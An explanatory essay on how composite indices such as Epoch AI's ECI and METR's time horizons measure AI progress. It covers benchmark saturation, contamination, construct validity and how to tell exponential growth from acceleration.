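# Measuring AI progress with a single index, and testing whether it grows exponentially

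## What a measure of AI progress has to do

A composite index of AI progress combines each AI model's scores on several tests into a single number. Analysts plot these numbers against the models' release dates, fit a line and estimate the rate of progress from its slope. People now cite these charts when they argue about how fast AI is improving and whether the pace has picked up.

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam from 2020 that covers subjects as varied as history, law, genetics and astronomy. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

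### Why one benchmark is not enough

MMLU was useful only briefly as a measure of AI progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3, the best language model when the exam appeared, scored 43.9%, where guessing would yield 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Scores rose by more than 42 points in three years and then nearly stopped rising, although the leading models kept improving. The newsletter article *BYOB* notes that these models made double-digit gains on other benchmarks while their MMLU scores stood still.

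A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that benchmarks also fail to separate very weak models, because a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. A benchmark can therefore rank models only when they score somewhere in the middle. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score nothing on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and far easier test.

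Models pass through the middle of a benchmark's score range quickly. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older benchmarks saturated more often.

When a benchmark becomes too easy to rank new models, researchers write a harder one. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, after one year; MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU in 2024; and BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced BIG-Bench Hard in 2025, with the best general-purpose model scoring 23.9% on it. The harder test can rank new models, but it breaks the time series, because a score of 24% on the new test can't be compared directly with a score near 100% on the old one. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* concludes that constant replacement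 leaves no basis for a long-term trend.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks the price of AI services, which requires a quality figure for each model. It rejects using any single benchmark for this because none covers all the models, benchmarks saturate and are retired during the period under study, and each would bring its own defects into the result. A usable measure therefore has to place models from different years on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

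The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, is one of the two most discussed measures of AI progress. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two values are a convention, so a model's score is informative only when compared with other models' scores.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it does not measure how long the model can run unattended.

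A wide range of tasks delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November it added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), the METR staff who wrote that update, say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

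### From tests to a claim

Getting from test results to a claim such as "AI progress is exponential" takes six steps, and something can go wrong at each.

1. Researchers choose tasks. They may end up with tasks that are easy to score and unlike the work anyone cares about.
2. They run models on the tasks and record scores. A score can rise because the answers were in the model's training data, or stall because the answer key is wrong.
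3. They combine the scores into an index. One number hides the difference between a model that is strong in coding and one that is strong with images, and another recipe might rank the two the other way round.
4. They select models and attach dates to them, which yields a series. A different selection can give a different slope.
5. They fit a curve. Several shapes may pass equally well through the same points and separate only after the last one.
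6. They draw a conclusion. It may reach well beyond the tasks that went in at the start.

These faults have occurred in practice. *BYOB* reports that OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark on which the major companies had been competing, and in February 2026 declared it no longer suitable. Of the problems that OpenAI's best model could not solve consistently, 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. Three leading models, given little more than a task's identifier, could also reproduce the original fix from memory, which raised scores.

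The choice of index also affects which models enter the series, because most trend lines follow the frontier, meaning the best-scoring models available at a given date. Ho and colleagues, for example, keep only models that set a new record on release. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, defined the frontier by the ECI, then repeated its tests with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, and with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Two of its three findings kept their direction under both alternatives. The third held on Chatbot Arena but not on the Artificial Analysis index.

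The reception of METR's first time-horizon paper in 2025 is an example of the last step. METR wrote that if its results carried over to real software work, then within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that take a person a month. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* argues that readers ignored the condition, widened "software tasks" to most jobs, and treated the forecast as a date for human-level AI.

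An error early in the measurement process is hard to spot in the final result. The shaded band around a trend line usually reflects how much the points scatter around the line, and the points can lie close to it even if the tasks were badly chosen.

### Four shapes of growth

Let y be the quantity on the chart, t the time in years and a the value of y at the start.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year: y = a + bt.

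A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor every year, following y = a·e^(rt), where r is the growth rate. Its doubling time T is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r, so the same formula can be written more readably as y = a·2^(t/T).

In faster-than-exponential (or superexponential) growth, the yearly growth factor itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. One example is y = a·2^(t + t²/10). Another is the hyperbola y = a/(1 − t/s), which becomes infinite at the finite date s. METR (2026) sees a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon. In that case, the growth of time horizons must at some point become faster than any exponential, though METR adds that there is little data on how this would happen.

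Logistic growth is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off below a ceiling K: y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where m is the date when y reaches half of K.

All four curves in the table start at 1. The exponential doubles every year, and the logistic curve has the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear, 1 + t | Exponential, 2^t | Faster than exponential, 2^(t + t²/10) | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
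|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 48.5 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 776 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | about 21,600 | 72.1 |

After two years the exponential and logistic columns differ by less than 3%, far below the noise in any AI measurement. After eight years they differ by a factor of 3.5. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its data. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, a small change in them can shift the estimated ceiling greatly.

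The logistic curve is a stretched and shifted copy of one basic function, the logistic function:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises from near 0 when x is far below zero to near 1 when x is far above it. It equals about 0.12 at x = −2, 0.5 at x = 0 and about 0.88 at x = 2. When x is far below zero, e^(−x) is so large that adding 1 to it hardly matters, so σ(x) is almost exactly e^x and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. At x = −4, for example, σ(x) is 0.0180 and e^x is 0.0183.

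This field also uses the same function with ability in place of time. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as σ of a slope times the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so a gap of zero means a score of 50%. If capability on that scale rises at a constant rate, the score on any one benchmark will still follow an S-curve over time, and it will flatten at the top only because the benchmark has a maximum score.

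### Reading a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 64 to 128. Exponential growth climbs by one such step per doubling time, which makes it a straight line. The algebra is short. Taking base-2 logarithms of y = a·2^(t/T) gives

log₂ y = log₂ a + t/T

and this is the equation of a line with slope 1/T, in doublings per year. Linear growth on the same axis bends over and gets flatter, logistic growth runs straight and then levels off, and faster-than-exponential growth curves upwards.

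The doubling time is the time between two points on the fitted line divided by the number of doublings between them. If the line rises from 3 to 96 in 35 months, it has doubled five times (6, 12, 24, 48, 96), so the doubling time is seven months. When the later value divided by the earlier one is not a whole power of two, the formula is T = (elapsed time) × ln 2 / ln(later value / earlier value).

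Anyone who says that AI capability grows exponentially needs to say which quantity is growing, because the same trend can be linear in one unit and exponential in another. Ho and colleagues describe the same models and scores both ways. In their index units, the frontier gained about 0.55 a year, which is linear growth. When they convert those units into time horizons, measured in hours of human work, the same gain multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year, a doubling time of four to five months.

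### Growth, exponential growth and acceleration

People use these charts to make three different claims, often together: that capability has grown, that it has grown exponentially, and that its growth has sped up.

Growth is the easiest to establish. It requires a measure that ranks models correctly and a later model that scores higher than an earlier one by more than the noise.

Testing whether progress is exponential requires measuring the sizes of the gaps between models as well as the models' order, on a scale where "twice as much" is meaningful. The data must cover several doublings, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch, whatever the axis. The exponential must also be compared with other curves, and that comparison can be inconclusive. METR found that an exponential fitted its time horizons for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or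 a hyperbola did, but *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the task results with a different statistical model and could not tell exponential from superexponential growth.

Showing that progress has accelerated requires still more, because an analyst must estimate one rate before some date and another after it, each from only part of the data. The difference between the two rates must be larger than the errors in both estimates. The analyst must also show that no change in the tests or the selection of models around that date could have produced the apparent acceleration by itself.

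The last two claims are easy to confuse in everyday language, because an exponential gets steeper on a linear axis. The one in the table adds 1 in the first year and 128 in the eighth. But its doubling time is always one year, and on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line. A time horizon that doubles every seven months for a decade has therefore not accelerated in the sense that matters here. It would have accelerated if the doubling time had dropped from seven months to four. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* makes the two claims separately, and the second more tentatively. It reports that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024".

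On an index such as the ECI, steady progress is a straight line on an ordinary axis. Acceleration makes the line steeper, and analysts express it as a ratio of slopes. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic estimated that the line for the company's own version of the ECI had been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such a claim requires a steady earlier trend and a unit that means the same thing at both ends of the scale, but it doesn't require assuming exponential growth.

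A measurement can be precise enough to show that AI is improving but too imprecise to show whether progress is accelerating. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by April METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-4's time horizon three years earlier was about 4 minutes, so any value in that interval shows clear growth. The recent pace is much less certain. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 3 hours. The doubling time over the six months between the two releases was therefore about eight months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, slightly slower than the old trend, and about six weeks if it was 66 hours. In April 2026, Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artifact.

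## Choosing the benchmarks, and whether one number can sum them up

An index can only reflect abilities that its benchmarks test, so the choice of benchmarks determines what the number means. According to Epoch AI, the ECI combined scores from 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, and these covered very different domains. They include FrontierMath for mathematics, GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science, and SWE-bench Verified, which has models fix bugs in real software. OSWorld tests agent work, in which a model takes many steps on its own, by having the model operate a computer. VPCT tests vision by showing models pictures of simple physical set-ups and asking what will happen next.

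Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The mix of benchmarks changes over time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that Epoch had begun tracking nine more in June, on subjects such as agent work, cybersecurity, forecasting and research-level physics, and then another 13, seven of which went into the ECI. Testers seldom run old models on new benchmarks, so a 2026 model's score depends partly on skills that nobody tested in a 2023 model.

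The ECI's weights depend on how researchers group questions into benchmarks, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make its content count double, with no change to the questions. A domain with many small benchmarks therefore has more influence than a domain with one large one. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which avoid part of the problem for readers interested in those fields.

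### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how far a test score is evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts assess the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Reasoning was among the most common subjects. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, because researchers use many competing definitions or have no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

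Benchmark designers often chose questions for convenience. Of the benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from earlier ones, and 12.3% took all their questions from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Contestants work without calculators, so the questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict how well it calculates with larger numbers.

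These percentages may not hold for the benchmarks in the ECI. The review covered conference papers up to 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Also, when two of the experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

Another way to examine validity is to compare how benchmarks rank models. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Among capability benchmarks, they mostly didn't find the expected difference, except in summarisation. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did.

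Some benchmarks also seem to be mislabeled. BBQ is a test of social bias, but the accuracy developers usually report ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. One question describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to know. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

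This result means that sorting benchmarks by their labels is a poor way to balance an index. But if knowledge and reasoning tests rank models almost identically, combining them in one number loses little.

### The tilt towards tasks a computer can grade

Researchers prefer tasks that software can mark, because this makes marking cheap and consistent. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the one in the key, and 40.7% used it alone. A language model served as a judge in 17.1%, and 13.0% used human ratings. Benchmarks therefore include many questions with one short answer and few tasks such as giving advice or writing a good essay.

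The marking method also affects the rankings. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). The researchers estimated how much more strongly two benchmarks correlate when they share a subject, and when they share an answer format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a subject, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers classified formats only by whether a language model was the judge, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of subject vanished. Benchmarks can therefore agree partly because the same kind of judge marked them. The ECI is probably less affected, since part of the sample consisted of refusal tests, which measure safety.

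### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or very similar ones, were in a model's training data. This can happen even if developers act in good faith, because public questions spread across the web. GSM8K, a set of school word problems published in 2021, is a well-known case. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, and conclude that contamination has probably helped raise GSM8K scores over the years. They add that developers keep the training methods that improve results on popular benchmarks, so the methods gradually become fitted to those benchmarks even if no questions leak.

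Contamination can distort a trend more than a comparison between two models of the same age. No model from 2020 could have seen the GSM8K questions, but any later model might have. Part of the improvement from old models to new ones may therefore be memorization, and averaging over many benchmarks removes this error only if most of them are uncontaminated. Benchmark designers can guard against contamination by keeping some questions secret, or by writing new ones and comparing scores on the two sets.

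Errors in the answer key, such as those in MMLU, tend to make a trend too flat, whereas leaked questions tend to make it too steep. These errors lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores, because weak models would have failed most of the affected questions anyway. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks have high error rates. A benchmark can have both faults at once, as SWE-bench Verified did, and there is no reason to expect their effects to cancel out.

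### How far the benchmarks agree

One number would be enough if every benchmark put the models in the same order. Epoch AI used rank correlations to measure this agreement. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks order the models identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The ECI had a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, though some of that agreement is automatic because the ECI is computed from them. The lowest correlation with a component was 0.46, so at least one benchmark orders the models quite differently from the ECI.

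Principal component analysis shows how few numbers are needed to describe most of the differences between models. Suppose there are two benchmarks, one in coding and one in mathematics. Each model is a point on a chart of one score against the other. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud along a diagonal. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and it corresponds to being better at both. The second is at right angles to the first, and corresponds to being better at coding than at mathematics, or the reverse. The same method works with 40 benchmarks, where the cloud has 40 dimensions. Each component is a weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation left over by the components before it.

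Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a high score on it means doing better on everything. The second had large positive weights on agent tasks, such as operating a computer or working in a simulated company, and negative weights on video understanding, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI nicknamed it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

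Ho and colleagues say that two components explain most of the variance. In the original analysis, however, Epoch AI compared the components with those of random data of the same shape and found the second only "borderline significant", while the rest looked like noise. Many models also lacked scores on many benchmarks, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from the nearest matches in the data, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

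### Models with different strengths

The same specialisation shows up in the residuals, which are the gaps between models' real scores on a benchmark and the scores predicted from their places on the index. Ho and colleagues found that the predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

Two benchmarks were exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models such as Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, in which models identify where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into code and Google DeepMind more into images.

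Such differences are small compared with several years of general progress, but they matter more for deciding which model holds the record at a given moment. The ten best models in the paper lay within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year.

### Why agreement does not prove one underlying ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single factor, general intelligence, to explain it. The first component of AI scores looks similar, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. In what it calls the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be improved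 separately, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds.

A simple calculation shows how strong correlations can arise in the contingent world. Suppose developers improve coding and vision by entirely separate work, and both happen to advance at the same steady rate. Each model's score on either benchmark is then its release date plus a deviation of its own, and the deviations in coding and vision are unrelated. The correlation between the two benchmarks is

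r = V(date) / (V(date) + V(deviation))

where V stands for variance and both quantities are in years of progress. If release dates have a standard deviation of two years and the deviations one of half a year, r = 4 / (4 + 0.25), or 0.94. For models released close together, with a standard deviation of three months, r = 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.25), which is only 0.2. The two skills are equally unrelated in both cases.

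This effect appears in the real data. The models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models so far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for its ranking to differ from those of other benchmarks.

Size has the same effect as age. Large models usually beat small ones at nearly everything, and the open models in the study by Desai and colleagues ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so age alone does not explain them. But the researchers did not remove the effect of general ability, and a wide range of sizes could by itself make scores on knowledge and reasoning tests correlate.

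Studies also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023. One, by Burnell and co-authors, found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and the other, by Ilić, found a single general factor. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can uncover the structure of ability only if the tests cover most of what matters, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a collection for people.

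Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, but it is not conclusive, because such training might also generalise. An unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for could test this, but outsiders do not know what the training data contain.

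An index can track progress on its own benchmarks whether one ability drives performance on every task or each skill needs separate work. In the first case, tasks outside the index should improve as it rises, but in the second they may lag until someone works on them.

### Adding people to the scale

To give the capability scale a reference point outside AI, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered scores from groups of people into Ho and colleagues' framework, treating each group as if it were an AI model. With all 38 benchmarks included, average humans received a higher capability estimate than experts in the relevant field.

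This was partly because different groups had taken different tests. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which people find easy. Three volunteers solved VPCT almost perfectly, for example. Better-educated people had mostly taken hard science tests. On GPQA Diamond, people with or working towards doctorates in other fields scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The statistical model rated the common-sense tests as difficult because AI models did poorly on them, and this raised the rating it gave average people.

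Removing eight benchmarks restored a sensible order, with average humans at 0.55, experts at 2.54 (level with Gemini 2.5 Pro) and top performers at 4.53. Filling the gaps with assumed scores also moved most expert groups back above average humans, so missing data were part of the problem. But more data cannot remove the underlying conflict, because on a single axis a benchmark that is much harder than another for AI models should also be harder for people, and this doesn't hold for visual puzzles and science exams.

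A follow-up from September 2026 uses four axes instead of one. It is based on multidimensional item response theory, a version of the statistics of educational testing in which each test-taker has several abilities. The expected score on a benchmark is

c + (1 − c) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's loadings (how much each ability helps on it), d is its difficulty, σ is the logistic function, and c is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a four-option exam. Because the abilities add up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The designers also tried a version in which a test-taker needs all of a benchmark's abilities at once, but it failed to converge.

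The data were too sparse to determine the axes. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The designers therefore added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as less expert groups on every axis, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes. The designers named each axis after inspecting the benchmarks that depend on it most.

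| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models against people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles: ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks: Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
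| Legacy question answering | Older tests: OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since no current model has taken the defining tests |

Four axes predicted left-out scores far better than one, raising their log-probability by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. That comparison included the human groups and the benchmarks that people find easy, which a single axis fits worst, so the gain for AI models alone is probably smaller. The frontier also moved at different rates on different axes, which a single index would blend together, and it seemed to be speeding up only on the agentic axis.

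The human comparisons are less certain than the axes. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis and somewhat higher on fluid intelligence, and these runs fitted the scores as well as the other six. In those four runs, the best models were close to passing every human group at agent work but trailed average humans on abstract puzzles. The frontier models' positions hardly changed. The ambiguity comes from the human data, which include only a handful of measurements for agent work.

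### Starting from a definition

All the indices so far start with existing benchmarks and use statistics to find what those benchmarks have in common. The alternative is to decide first what the number should mean. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test data. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

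| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

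The row for long-term memory storage shows the advantage of this approach. Neither model could retain new information from one session to the next, so each gets no credit for that tenth of the total. An index like the ECI leaves out any ability that no benchmark tests. The definition also specifies tasks instead of fixed questions, so testers can write new questions and avoid leaked material. However, people have to grade the results by hand, and different graders may reach different totals.

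Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the weights are a matter of choice. If only the first four abilities in the table counted, GPT-5 would score 90% and GPT-4 45%. They also warn that a system that scored 90% in total but had no long-term memory would be seriously impaired, and they advise reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores because strength in one ability can then make up for the absence of another. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p, which includes the ordinary average (p = 1), the geometric mean (p = 0), and the harmonic mean (p = −1), which low scores reduce the most. Averaging the results from p = −1 to p = 1 gives GPT-5 a score of 24% instead of 58% (one point above the published total), and GPT-4 a score of 7% instead of 27%.

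However, the stricter figures depend on how Fourati handles scores of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one hundredth instead would give about 39% for the same model. The objection to simple addition still holds, but 24% isn't a more natural measure of GPT-5 than 57%.

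*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that however well psychologists have validated a test on people, it remains an open question whether the test measures the same thing in machines. For example, reciting a long list of digits shows something about a person's memory that helps to predict their other abilities, but the same feat may predict much less about a language model.

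Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind similarly divide general intelligence into ten faculties and propose a procedure for testing them. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to create the tests, so the definition came before the benchmarks. Defining intelligence first makes the meaning of a score clearer, but it doesn't supply a long series of results. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only two models, too few to show whether growth is linear, exponential or something else.

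## How benchmarks saturate and what that does to a trend

Even a benchmark that tests the right ability can distort a trend, because the same gain in capability changes a percentage score more in the middle of its range than near the ends. Ho and colleagues fit a logistic formula to benchmark scores. Under that formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, one extra unit of capability raises a score from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98% and from 1% only to 2.7%.

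In the table, capability rises by two units every year. The last column is for a test with four options per question, where guessing earns 25% and the answer key is wrong for 7% of questions.

| Year | Score on a test running from 0% to 100% | Score with a 25% floor and a 93% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 25.2% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 84.9% |
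| 5 | 98.2% | 91.8% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 92.8% |

A reader who saw only years 1 to 3 would think progress was growing explosively, and one who saw only years 4 to 6 would think it was stopping.

How fast scores rise depends on the benchmark's slope. If the questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and models soon go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all. Going from 10% to 90% requires a capability gain of 4.4 divided by the slope. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, this takes two years on a benchmark with a slope of 4.

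The S-shape is an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted left-out scores about as well. If a benchmark followed that line, its scores would rise steadily and then stop at 100% without slowing down first.

### Guessing and wrong answer keys

With a floor c and a ceiling u, the expected score is

c + (u − c) · σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

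Ho and colleagues mention both limits but fit a curve that runs from 0% to 100%. This simplification matters most for scores near either limit. On MMLU, for example, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. With a slope of 1 and no correction, that rise corresponds to 0.37 units of capability. With a floor of 25%, it corresponds to 0.83 units if the ceiling is 93.5% and 1.2 units if the ceiling is 92%. An analyst who overestimated the share of faulty questions by 1.5 points would therefore overestimate the progress between the two models by more than 40%.

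Even careful designers can badly misjudge the highest score a benchmark allows. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives Epoch AI's original estimate that 7% of FrontierMath's problems were faulty. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the set. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed similar.

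When every model fails a problem, scores alone cannot show whether the problem is too hard or its answer key is wrong. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models available then could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, even with many attempts at each problem. Some of the remaining 30% probably had wrong answer keys.

### How fast benchmarks have saturated

Recent benchmarks have gone from hard to nearly solved much faster than MMLU did.

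| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 90.2% (GPT-4.1, 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.9% (Claude 2.1, November 2023) | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 10% (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, October 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected version) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% (GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026) | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |

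GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with doctorates answer 65% correctly and that Astra scores 96.3%. The Claude 2.1 figure comes from Keenable's *Claude’s highest reported GPQA score rose 59.4 points in 27 months*, a tally of published results whose test settings vary.

The leading models' scores on the benchmark are now too close to show much about which model is better at science. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, lists six models from three companies with scores between 92.6% and 96.0%. Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 1.4 points, or about three questions. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test of research workflows, Astra scores 64.6% and Sol scores 22.4%.

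Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, took less than a year to saturate. The record was 10% in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, and that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The last 50-point rise reflects both a better model and a corrected answer key, so it can't be used to measure three months' progress.

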